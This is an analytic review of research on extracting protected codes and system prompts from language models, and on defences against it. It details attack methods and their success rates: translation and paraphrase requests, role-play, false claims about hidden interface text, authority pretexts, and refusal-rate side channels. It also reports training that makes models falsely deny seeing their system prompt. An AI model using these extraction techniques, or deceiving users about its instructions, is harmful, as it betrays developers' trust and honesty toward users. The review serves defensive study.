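The missing experiment would apply role probes during a secret-guarding test. The user would ask for the same code in each version, but as himself, as an intern, as the chief executive, or by having the model play the bored clerk. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a similar comparison for conflicting instructions, in which a single user message attributes a requirement to either a CEO or an intern. If the clerk version produced the code while the user's message kept its high Userness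 and low Systemness, role confusion would not be the reason. If the chief executive version produced it under the same conditions, the model would have correctly identified the message as the user's and treated his claim of authority as true.

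## How often the framing works

The audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how often models reveal a secret. They took their list of models from OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through one interface. On 6 October 2026 the list had 363 entries, not counting duplicates. The researchers used the secret-guarding test described earlier, gave every model the same random code, and counted only an exact copy of it as disclosure.

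Of the 363 models, 296 disclosed the code at least once and 50 never did. The researchers could not test the other 17, which produced only audio, had gone offline, or required proof of age. The disclosure rate was 82% across all the models and 86% among those tested.

These percentages give every model in the catalogue equal weight, including small ones that few companies use, so they don't reflect the mix of chatbots that people actually encounter. They also cover every technique the attacker tried, most of which involved no persona.

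### Most disclosures needed no character

Requests to translate, rewrite, adapt or reformat the model's instructions produced 239 of the 296 first disclosures, or 81%. The first of these in the audit asked for a French translation, and 116 models included the code in it. Another 67 disclosed the code when asked to rewrite their instructions in simpler English and keep the code as written. Later requests asked for other languages, a version adapted to a foreign market, or a new layout.

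In all these cases the model was still a helpful assistant doing routine office work. The user assigned no character and usually claimed no special position. The system prompt even listed translation among the forbidden ways of revealing the code. The models may have failed to detect that a harmless-looking editing job conflicted with the rule.

A few of the successful techniques come closer to the framings in which a user changes the model's situation. In one, the user asked the model to play both an attacker and its target, and to write the target's answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, disclosed the code for the first time in response to this request. In this role-play, the model plays a guard much like itself, rather than a careless clerk, in an invented conversation where the guard gives in.

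Another 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, disclosed the code after the user told them that the interface hid a certain kind of text and asked them to think inside it. Damianakis and Psounis would probably classify this request as scenario framing, since it gives the model false information about its surroundings. It doesn't involve a character either. In this audit, a false statement about the software produced more first disclosures than any request to play a character.

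Claims of authority produced few first disclosures. A user who claimed to be conducting a compliance audit and gave a case number obtained one. Three more models revealed the code when asked to repeat their instructions word for word for an audit, though that request might have worked without the pretext. Gradual commitment, in which the user secured small agreements before asking for the code, also produced one first disclosure, after five messages. The study's appendix lists three models under authority claims, apparently because it groups the compliance audit with gradual commitment and a third technique that succeeded once.

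### Why the order of trials matters

Each model was tested only until it disclosed the code, so each new technique was tried mainly on models that had resisted the earlier ones. The results therefore don't show that translation is a hundred times as effective as a claim of authority.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two techniques each work on 80 out of 100 models, and that 78 of those models are the same. The technique tried first gets 80 first disclosures and the other gets 2. If the researchers reverse the order, the scores reverse too.

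The real audit had the same problem on a larger scale. By the time the attacker tried the compliance audit and gradual commitment, 234 models had already disclosed the code. Many of those models might also have disclosed it in response to the compliance audit. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues make the same point about languages, attributing French's 119 first disclosures largely to the attacker trying it first. They did not repeat each technique on each model, so the audit gives no success rate for any technique.

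The order also obscured a persona's effect on the models where it might have been most interesting to test. The catalogue includes models that hobbyists trained specifically for role-play, such as MythoMax 13B and Euryale 70B, which should be especially prone to leaks if role adherence causes them. Both disclosed the code in response to the French translation request, so their first disclosures don't show how they would have responded to the careless clerk persona.

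### The models that kept the code

The 50 models that never disclosed the code include many of the newest from the largest companies. Among them are OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.6 and 4.7. About half are OpenAI models. Several are variants of the same model, such as an ordinary and a "Pro" version, so there are fewer than 50 separate designs.

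In some model families, one version disclosed the code and the next did not. This happened between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. But newer models were not always more resistant. GPT-5, from August 2025, did not disclose the code, while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro did not disclose it either, but its "ultraspeed" variant did.

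A human researcher steered the attacking agent against these hardest models, and the tactics named in this part of the audit include personas and fiction. Neither produced a disclosure, but it is easy to read too much into that result because of how the researchers grouped the attempts.

The researchers pooled the persona attempts with a different technique, forged system messages. The pooled group covers 50 models and 99 conversations, about two per model, and the researchers used the persona, a ready-made one called ENI, on only some of them. The fiction group is smaller, with 44 conversations on eight models, and consists mostly of requests in invented languages, such as Quenya and Lojban, and poetry designed to get past a model's defences. These attempts provide little evidence about whether a story about an indiscreet travel agent would have worked.

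One of the persona or forged-message attempts got part of the code out of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but the audit does not count this as a disclosure because the match was not exact.

MiMo's refusals also leaked information. It repeated a list of random three-character strings in all 20 trials, but when the researchers added the first three characters of the code to the list, it refused in 8 of 20, sometimes explaining that an item overlapped with protected information. When the fragment's first letter was in lower case, it refused in 3 of 20. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused in 10 of 20 trials when the correct fragment was present and in none otherwise, while Gemini 3.8 Flash always repeated the list. An attacker could in principle test guesses piece by piece by tracking how often a model refuses. The risk would be greater for a company whose discount code is a short word than for the audit's code of 16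 random characters.

### How small chances add up

A persona that fails twice on a model may still work on the fiftieth attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 2%, the probability of at least one success is about 18% after ten attempts, passes 50% after 35, and reaches the 87% mentioned earlier after 100.

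The formula also shows that a run of failures proves little. If all 99 conversations in the pooled persona group had the same chance of success, zero successes would be compatible with any chance up to about 3%, since 0.97⁹⁹ is about 5%. At 3%, an attacker with 100 attempts would obtain the code about 95% of the time. The 44 fiction attempts are compatible with a chance of up to about 6.6%.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe Freysa, a public competition in 2024 in which a language model controlled a prize fund under a rule never to transfer the money. After 481 failed attempts, the next message persuaded it to hand over $47,000. If each message had about a 0.2% chance of success, a developer who tested the system with 100 messages would have had an 82% chance of seeing none succeed.

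However, the assumption of independence is doubtful, mainly because p varies between targets. If half of all deployed assistants disclosed a secret in 4% of attempts and the other half never did, the average would still be 2%, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant would succeed would be only 49%. Whenever p varies between targets, putting the average into the formula overstates the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen one.

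In the audit, the attacker's success varied by model. Many models disclosed the code at the first request. In the phase focused on the hardest models, the attacker held about 2,700 conversations and obtained the code once, from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A uniform 2% chance of success per conversation would have produced about 54 successes.

Attempts on a single model can also be linked. A model that refuses a request will probably refuse the same wording again, especially when the software always picks the most likely next token. Within a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the context for the next attempt. In Jordan's experiments, an earlier refusal made some models more likely to comply with the next request and others less likely.

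Adaptive attackers create the opposite kind of dependence between attempts. They learn from each refusal and can become more likely to succeed as they continue, so the formula may understate the danger. This is one reason researchers who test defences increasingly use adaptive attackers. For a company, the 87% is best read as a warning that a 2% disclosure rate is not small, not as a forecast.

### Role-play beside other techniques

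The audit cannot show whether role-play works better or worse than other methods, but a study with a more balanced design can. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as checking a calendar or choosing a job candidate. Using existing copies of six popular sites, they planted text in places that ordinary users can edit, to try to make the agent click a button or link that led away from its task.

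Korgul and colleagues tested planted texts that each combined one of seven principles of persuasion with one of five methods of manipulating a model. They tried all 35 combinations on 18 tasks with six models, for a total of 3,780 runs. The agents clicked in 948 runs (25%), with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

Role-play and storytelling accounted for 154 of the 948 successes, or 16.2%. That share would be 20% if all five methods worked equally well. The design gave each method 756 runs, so role-play succeeded in about 20% of its runs. The same calculation gives about 31% for suffixes designed to confuse the model, 30% for planted reasoning steps, 30% for a series of examples in which a model complies, and 15% for plain orders to ignore earlier instructions.

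Role-play therefore did better than a bare order and worse than the other three methods. The methods overlap somewhat, because Korgul and colleagues describe the planted reasoning steps as combined with role-play. Every text also included a persuasion principle, and there was no unmanipulated version for comparison, so the 20% does not measure the effect of role-play alone.

The results for the persuasion principles are relevant to the other two explanations. Appeals to consistency, the principle behind gradual commitment, succeeded in about 31% of runs, and appeals to authority in about 24%. Meincke and colleagues also found that consistency worked better than authority. But an attacker who plants a paragraph can only mention an earlier commitment, and would need a conversation to get the model to make one.

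The form of the bait mattered more than any of this. In a direct comparison on the copy of Gmail, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked 46% of buttons and 6% of links with the same text. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% and 9%. In a less controlled study, a difference this large could easily hide the effect of a persona. A click shows that the agent obeyed an outsider, but the benchmark does not measure whether the agent would then reveal a secret.

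*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) reports lower figures for role-play. It sorts 250 hand-written prompts into ten categories of 25. Against the strongest of three defences, 12% of the prompts that assign an unrestricted persona succeeded, the lowest rate of any category. Prompts with a fictional or hypothetical frame succeeded 28% of the time, and instructions hidden in codes or unusual characters succeeded 76% of the time.

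Wang calculated these percentages with a program that imitates the filters in front of an email assistant. The experiment did not use a language model, so the percentages do not describe how one behaves. Because Wang counted every prompt that got through as a success, every category scores 100% with no filter. The stronger filters look for patterns typical of role-play, so the drop from 68% under a simple keyword filter to 12% reflects how well those patterns match the prompts.

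The paper concludes that persona attacks are "effectively solved" for the most advanced models, but its figure for those models is 12%, the same as for the strongest filter. It seems justified to conclude only that people who assign personas tend to use stock phrases, which a filter can recognise more easily than a story. Even this conclusion rests on a difference between 3 and 7 prompts out of 25.

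Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) report more alarming results in *PrompTrend*. They collected 198 attacks shared on forums such as Reddit and Discord between January and May 2025, and tried them on nine commercial models. Psychological attacks, in which they include role-play and narrative framing, did significantly better than technical ones. How the attacks were collected may explain part of this. People share what has worked for them, so the role-play prompts that survive on a forum are likely to be better than the 25 that a researcher writes for a category. The study also did not test whether models keep a secret.

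### Role-play against protected information

Studies that do involve protected information rarely isolate role-play. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a confidential fact and a password, and told them to reveal the fact only to users who supplied the password. GPT-4o generated 500 such scenarios, each with one request that included the password and one that did not. As in the audit, a program looked for exact matches. But this study tested each model on hundreds of different secrets, so the result is a rate rather than a yes or no.

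The researchers then placed the same requests inside a fixed template that described the conversation as hypothetical, educational and fictional. The template also included an instruction to fulfil every request and a claim that no password was necessary. The table shows how often some of the models revealed the fact or the password to users without the password, and how often they correctly answered users who had it.

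| Model | Disclosed without password: plain request (%) | Disclosed without password: template (%) | Answered with password: plain request (%) | Answered with password: template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 37.8 |
| o3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 2.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 59.6 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.6 | 49.4 | 58.4 | 72.8 |
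| Qwen 3 14B | 5.6 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 90.0 |

The same text had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro but made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash disclose something in most scenarios, a difference that an average across models would hide. GPT-4o disclosed nothing, but under the template it also refused most users who had the right password. Sam and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained its models to refuse any request inside a familiar jailbreak. If so, GPT-4o recognised the template and did not apply the password rule. The o3 model did well both at protecting the information and at accepting users with the right password.

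The experiment shows that a prompt template containing a fictional frame can make a model that almost never leaks protected information leak it most of the time. It does not isolate the effect of the fiction, because the template also ordered the model to fulfil every request and denied that a password was necessary. Either of these could account for most of the increase. The template also did not assign the model a character, which limits what the result shows about persona framing. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and models released by the same companies in 2026 resisted extraction in the audit.

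In a much smaller study, *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave the model a persona from the start. The model played a computer game character, a nobleman called John, and its system prompt told it never to tell the player about his hidden connection to a group called the Shadow Council. The researchers sent 30 single messages to one model with 3.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and judged the replies by hand. They counted three replies as leaks, including one after a request to pretend that the conversation was a dream.

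The replies make even this modest count doubtful. In the dream, John says he has heard whispers about the Council, but he doesn't admit to belonging to it. In another reply, he is surprised that the player was a member. Only the third, in which John says he seeks the Council's knowledge, is close to a confession, and there the player had used no pretence and had just asked John to trust him with the truth. If the secret had been a random 16-character code, nobody would have had to interpret the replies. The study is more useful for showing how hard it is to score a leak in fiction, where a hint may be good acting or a broken rule.

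At the other end of the scale, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested 14,904 custom GPTs for *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions and offer in OpenAI's store, so they resemble the travel company's assistant more closely than a bare model does. Role-play was effective against 96.51% of them, the largest share for any of the seven kinds of attack tested. System prompt leakage was effective against 92.90%, phishing against 91.22% and social engineering against 80.08%.

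The survey lists role-play and system prompt leakage as separate weaknesses, so the 96.51% figure for role-play does not measure how many custom GPTs reveal their instructions when a user assigns them a persona. The leakage figure is the relevant one for a company with information to protect, and it does not depend on role-play.

Ogundoyin and colleagues report that role-play also worked on uncustomised ChatGPT-4o and 4.5. Much of the weakness may therefore come from the underlying models, which OpenAI has since replaced, rather than from the people who wrote the instructions.

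Estimates of leakage vary with the sample and the method. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite another study of the same store, PRSA (2025), which extracted the system prompts of 52 of 100 popular apps with protection against leaks. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report recovering the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they tried, using an automated agent that chose among many techniques.

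The criterion for that last result was looser than the audit's. The researchers usually had no copy of the real prompt to compare, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers. Consistency is reasonable evidence, but a model could give the same plausible but wrong description several times. Recovering the general meaning of a prompt is also easier than obtaining a particular password, and most companies would mind it less.

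The following table sets out what each study contributes on framing in particular.

| Study | Date | Models | Target | Measure | Result for framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | 2026 | 363 in a catalogue, 346 testable | Random code in the system prompt | Exact code appears at least once | First disclosures: 8 from playing attacker and target, 1 from a claimed compliance audit, 1 from gradual commitment; none from later persona or fiction attempts |
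| Wang | 2026 | None; simulated filters | Email assistant | Prompt passes the filter | Strongest filter: 12% for personas, 28% for fictional frames |
| Korgul and colleagues | 2025 | 6 | Web agents | Agent clicks the planted element | Role-play: 16.2% of successes, about 20% of its own attempts |
| Sam and colleagues | 2025 | 12 | Fact protected by a password | Exact fact or password appears | Template with fiction and other pressure: 0% to 88% disclosed |
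| Shiomi and colleagues | 2025 | 1 small model | Game character's secret | Human judgement | 3 of 30, one of them with a dream |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 2025 | 14,904 custom GPTs | Seven kinds of weakness | Share open to each attack | Role-play: 96.51%, not a disclosure rate |

### The earlier password games

The secret-guarding tests of 2026 grew out of public games, whose success rates are now mostly of historical interest. Tensor Trust, published in 2024, covered nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The competition at the 2024 SaTML conference, where teams attacked and defended secrets, used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. The 2025 paper on Lakera's Gandalf used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. In the audit, every version of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini that the researchers could test disclosed the code, in most cases when asked to paraphrase its instructions.

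The games collected many ideas because thousands of people tried whatever occurred to them, but that freedom makes it hard to isolate the effect of role-play. A player who assigns a persona after twenty failed attempts differs from one who starts with a persona, and either may also change the request itself.

### Persona framing by itself

None of these studies compared the same request for a secret with and without a persona, so how much a persona adds to the disclosure rate is unknown for current models. Lu and colleagues found that personas had large effects, but their experiments tested harmful content rather than secrets, and their personas had the authority of a system prompt.

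In the audit, at least eight models disclosed the code when asked to play attacker and target, after resisting some simpler requests. Role-play was enough to get the code from these models, but it may not have been necessary, because a different request later in the queue might also have worked. The audit doesn't establish an upper limit on how many models role-play works on, because most of the models in the catalogue had already disclosed the code before role-play was tried.

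Measuring the effect of a persona would be practical. An experimenter would need roughly 600 conversations with the careless clerk and 600 without him to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disclosure from 2% to 5%. That makes 1,200 for one model and one persona, fewer than half as many as the audit used on its hardest models. With a few conversations per model, even a persona that more than doubled the disclosure rate would usually appear to have no effect.

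For the newest models from the largest companies, the evidence suggests that any one attempt is unlikely to succeed, at least for a random code and the techniques in the audit. However, there were far too few persona attempts to distinguish a model that never leaks from one that leaks once in fifty tries. With smaller and older models, which many companies use because they are cheap, a polite request for a translation is often enough to extract the information without a persona.

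A company's rule against role-play would not have applied to the 239 first disclosures that came from requests to translate, paraphrase or rearrange the instructions, because none of those requests involved a character.

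## Making persona instructions hold

A company could forbid its assistant to role-play, but customers have good reasons to want it. Someone using the travel company's assistant might ask it to play a waiter in Lisbon so she can practise ordering dinner. The company has also given the assistant its own character. A good defence therefore lets the model play a role without revealing the code.

Three measures show whether a defence works. Secrecy is the share of extraction attempts that fail to get the protected information. Persona stability is how consistently the model follows the developer's persona instruction. Role-play freedom is how often the model complies with harmless requests to play a character.

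An assistant that answers every message with the same refusal keeps its secret perfectly but has no freedom to role-play. An assistant that plays a clerk who complains about head office, but doesn't reveal the code, has both secrecy and role-play freedom. Persona stability also requires the assistant to return to its cheerful adviser persona when the role-play ends. Researchers mostly measure secrecy or obedience to the system prompt, and seldom check role-play freedom in the same test.

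### Better wording

The easiest defence is to rewrite the system prompt. The travel company could say that the code stays private whatever character, mode, story or game a user suggests, and that no character the assistant plays may decide to release it. The second rule covers a user who asks the assistant to play the head of sales, because that character would have no authority to release the code.

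In the 363-model audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, the prompt explicitly prohibited verse, riddles and games, but most models disclosed the code anyway. Every model had the same prompt, so the audit doesn't show how many more would have disclosed the code under a vaguer rule.

Developers may be tempted to add a rule for each new trick, but models follow long lists of rules less reliably. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a system prompt from a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules. Each rule required certain text under a certain condition, and no user tried to break the rules. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and two other models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number grew. The prompts that Mu and colleagues collected from public chatbots averaged 5.1 checkable rules. One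 rule that covers every character is probably safer than twenty that each name a trick, although newer models may handle long lists better.

More detailed instructions can also help. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for unwanted habits learned from their training data, then repeated the search with the full system prompts that Anthropic publishes for these models, which describe the intended behaviour at length. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The experiment did not involve secrets.

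Insisting on a rule has a smaller effect. In *Control Illusion*, six models followed a formatting rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user asked for the opposite, they obeyed the system prompt in an average of 24% of replies to short prompts and 26% to longer ones. Adding that the model must always follow the rule raised these averages to 33% and 31%. Llama 70B pointed out the conflict in 20% of its replies, more often than any other model, but obeyed the system prompt in only 31% of those.

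A prompt can also specify how the model should refuse. One system prompt in the collection by Mu and colleagues tells the model to play Carlos, a duck in Baltimore harbour who communicates only by quacking and gestures. Carlos has a secret backstory, which he may reveal only to a user who says a certain phrase. If someone tries to coax it out of him or make him break character, he must respond as a duck.

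Carlos can refuse without leaving his role, as can Aegis, the laboratory guard. On the self-perception account, each refusal also adds to the record of a duck who keeps his secret. The travel company's clerk could likewise refuse in character by saying that he dislikes the rules but wants to keep his job. Mu and colleagues used the duck as training material, so their work leaves open whether refusing in character protects a secret better than refusing plainly.

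### What wording achieved under repeated attack

Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, compared several ways of writing a prompt. Ten models answered questions about news, finance, law and medicine. Each prompt contained task instructions and two short documents. The user asked an ordinary question and added a request to print the earlier text. In a second message, the user repeated the request and complained that the model had forgotten it. A program counted a leak when a reply reproduced about 90% of the instructions or the documents.

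The leak rate rose from 17.7% after the first message to 86.2% after the second. For GPT-4, it rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. These figures apparently describe prompts without a confidentiality rule, since adding one was among the defences.

In a smaller comparison, the second message succeeded 57.5% of the time after an innocent question and 86.5% of the time after a first attempt, which the models had usually ignored. A developer who tests a prompt only with single messages could therefore badly overestimate its protection.

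The table shows the percentage of attempts that caused a leak under each kind of wording, for seven closed models and three open ones.

| Defence | Closed models, first message | Closed models, second message | Open models, second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 82.2 | 92.7 |
| Confidentiality rule with an order to refuse | 11.5 | 32.0 | 97.3 |
| Two worked examples of the task | 18.7 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
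| User's text in a separate message | 11.9 | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| Instructions on both sides of the user's text | 7.6 | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| Tags around each part of the prompt | 22.6 | 85.6 | 97.5 |
| All five together | 3.5 | 30.2 | 93.7 |

The confidentiality rule accounted for most of the reduction in leaks in the closed models and none of it in the open ones. An instruction seems to protect a secret only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow it. When Agarwal and colleagues also required a fixed output format and had another model rewrite the user's messages, leaks after the second message fell to 5.3% in the closed models, but only to 59.8% in the open ones.

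The worked examples showed the models how to answer questions, not how to refuse, so the result doesn't rule out that examples of refusal could help. The models sometimes leaked the examples themselves, so a developer who includes a sample refusal should put an invented code in it.

All ten models are now old, and the attack used no persona.

### Instruction drift and reminders

Instruction drift occurs when a model gradually stops following its system prompt during a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be instructed to reply in French and the other to be joyful. After eight rounds, they went back to each round, replaced the message to the copy being tested with a fixed question,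 and used a program to score how well the new answer followed the system prompt.

Across 200 conversations, obedience fell significantly within the eight rounds. The copy under test also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. A user who stays in a strong character for long enough might therefore draw an assistant towards that character without asking, though this experiment involved no attacker.

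Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. If αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token i at step t, and all the weights add up to 1, the share that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the tokens of the system prompt.

In one part of the smaller Llama 2 7B, this share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. The researchers offer a geometric explanation based on a simplified model, in which generated tokens stay within a narrow range of directions set by the system prompt, while the user's tokens widen that range. The drop in attention accompanied the drift, but that alone does not show that the drop caused it.

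Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and reduces the other attention weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.20 becomes about 0.45. They compared this with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which calculates next-token probabilities with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference.

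All three methods made the model more obedient but less accurate on a test of general knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did at least as well overall as the others. Repetition worked better late in a conversation, and guidance worked very well in the first round but faded. The comparison used only five system prompts and one model. Mu and colleagues later tried split-softmax on a newer Llama model and saw little improvement.

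Split-softmax and guidance could also make a model more likely to finish giving away a secret code correctly once a reply has begun to reveal it. Both strengthen the influence of the whole system prompt, which contains the code as well as the rule about it. This remains a conjecture because Li and colleagues tested obedience to instructions, not secrecy.

Repeated reminders have a different weakness. Because gpt-oss-20b identified system text largely by its position, it might not recognize a reminder late in the conversation as coming from the company. But repetition helped Llama 2, so a reminder may influence a model even if the model misidentifies its source.

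Drift also depends on the subject. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no system prompt. The models stayed close to their Assistant character when they helped with code or writing, and moved away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message predicted a model's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous reply poorly (R² was 0.10). If persona requests work the same way, a reminder should be most useful directly after the message that proposes a character, rather than at fixed intervals.

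### Training a model to rank instructions

How well an instruction's wording works depends on what the model has learned to follow, so developers also train models on examples of competing instructions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using two kinds of generated examples.

For compatible instructions, they had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of authority, so the request for a poem might be in the system prompt and the choice of language in the user's message. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the complete request.

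To produce examples of conflicting instructions, a model invented a system prompt with a rule, such as never to give legal advice, and wrote user messages that tried to trick the assistant into breaking it. The desired answer was usually what the assistant would have said without seeing the trick. If no such answer was possible, as when the user declared the assistant to be DAN, the desired answer was a refusal.

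The examples about prompt extraction followed the same plan. The model had to refuse explicit requests for the system prompt or a key inside it, but answer ordinary questions, such as whether it could browse the web. In some examples it had to pretend not to see the system prompt, for instance by replying that the user's message was the first in the chat. That reply protects the prompt by telling the user something false, although a plain refusal would be enough to protect it.

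Wallace and colleagues deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than a web browser. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on the attacks left out.

In one of their examples, the user disguised a message as a system note, claimed an exception to the usual rules, told the model to stay in character and asked for the password. The comparison model revealed it, while the model with hierarchy training refused. The example is encouraging, but the researchers took their password attacks from existing collections, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new training.

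The method also has a gap in how it handles role-play. Wallace and colleagues count even unrelated requests as misaligned, such as asking their car-sales bot about fluid dynamics. A request to play a harmless character unrelated to the company's business could be classed the same way. A request for the bored clerk combines a harmless instruction to play him with a harmful one to read out the code. Their technique of splitting requests suggests a better training example, in which the model plays the clerk but leaves out the code.

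Hierarchy training already restricted role-play somewhat. The trained model followed most harmless instructions nearly as often as the comparison model, but did worse on two deliberately difficult sets. One contained permissible questions about the system prompt. The other put harmless requests inside known jailbreak templates, which is roughly what users do when they set up an elaborate character for an innocent purpose. Wallace and colleagues expected no noticeable loss in typical use.

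### Successors and critics

Mu and colleagues made the training examples more realistic. They gathered 1,850 system prompts from public chatbots and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet identify the rules in each, then write about five user messages that respected the rules and five that conflicted with them. For the persona Carlos the duck, the conflicting messages included a threat to stop feeding him and a game in which he had to repeat a revealing sentence.

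They used some of this material for direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred answers came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from Mistral 7B, a weaker model that broke the rules more often.

Training on good answers alone produced modest gains, while adding the rejected answers produced large ones on some tests. After both stages, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every test. On the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, the share of successful attacks fell from 4.2% to zero. The model also completed slightly more of the users' tasks than before, so the drop did not come from refusing tasks.

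Agarwal and colleagues had less success with a simpler method. They trained Phi-3-mini, another small model, to refuse more than 1,300 extraction attempts. Without other defences, it leaked after the second message 97.2% of the time, compared with 95.5% before training. They suggest that the dataset was too small or that harmless-looking attacks were too hard to recognise. The untrained version leaked only 0.2% of the time when they combined all their wording and other external defences. So even for a small model, good instructions can matter more than narrow refusal training.

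Mu and colleagues also filled the context with examples of unrelated role-play and translation to see whether the model would abandon its own task. The examples distracted the model more when they were spread over past user and assistant messages than when they were all in one user message. Only the first layout presents the answers as the model's own, so the comparison resembles the one needed to test self-perception. But the layouts differ in other ways, so the result is weak evidence at best.

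Reasoning before answering solved only part of the problem. The reasoning model o3-mini was much better than GPT-4o at finding the relevant rule in a long context, but it did not improve as much on tests where instructions conflicted, and guarding a secret requires resolving such a conflict. DeepSeek R1, which also reasons, did worse than the small trained Llama on every test. Mu and colleagues point out that R1's chat template puts the system prompt into the conversation without marking it.

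*Control Illusion* is more sceptical of this approach. Fine-tuning brought only modest improvement in its experiments, and the paper calls for changes to model architecture. Mu and colleagues tried one such change, attaching a signal to every token to show which message role it came from. This helped a little on some tests but brought no clear gain against users trying to override the system prompt.

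OpenAI used its hierarchy methods to train GPT-4o mini, so this model's results give some idea of what the original training achieved in a commercial product. In *Control Illusion*, it obeyed the system prompt in only 46% of conflicts, although this was the best average of the six models, ahead of the larger GPT-4o.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* builds the severity of a violation into preference training, on the principle that overriding a platform's safety rules is worse than overriding a lower-level instruction. A developer's confidentiality rule would be at the second of the paper's five levels.

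Many of the newest commercial models kept the code secret in the 2026 audit, but the audit tested finished products, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from hierarchy training. It also doesn't show how these models treat harmless role-play.

### Training a stable character

A model's developer can also try to make discretion part of the Assistant's character. If that discretion carried over to every character the model plays, even the careless clerk would usually keep the code secret.

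Sturgeon and colleagues used a method called Open Character Training for their historical figures. For each character, they wrote a short constitution describing its voice and outlook, and had another model write answers that followed it. They trained the target model to prefer these answers to its own out-of-character ones, then fine-tuned it on descriptions of itself that it had written as the character.

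Character training affected the model more deeply than a persona instruction or ordinary fine-tuning did. With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's answers to open questions scored 59 out of 100 for fitting the character's outlook. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this score to 87, but the fine-tuned model reasoned consistently from the character's mistaken beliefs only 34.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% after character training. The smaller Qwen 3 8B reached 53.8% after character training.

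These experiments concern beliefs and did not include attempts to extract secrets, but they show that training can make a trait persist where a prompt changes little more than the model's outward performance. An AI company could state in such a constitution that the Assistant protects information others have entrusted to it, whatever character it is playing.

A stable character has disadvantages too. After character training, Llama usually defended the character's false beliefs when challenged, and an assistant that holds to its discretion as firmly might also ignore a legitimate correction. Training one character more deeply might also make the model worse at playing others, though the experiments did not measure this. If the travel company only rents access to a model, it could not do this training itself and would have to use the character its supplier provides.

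### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to keep a model in its Assistant character while it was running. Their technique, activation capping, uses the Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations that separates its default answers from fully role-played ones. At each token, the software measures how far the activations h extend along this axis v. If the value is below a threshold τ, the software raises it to τ:

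h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

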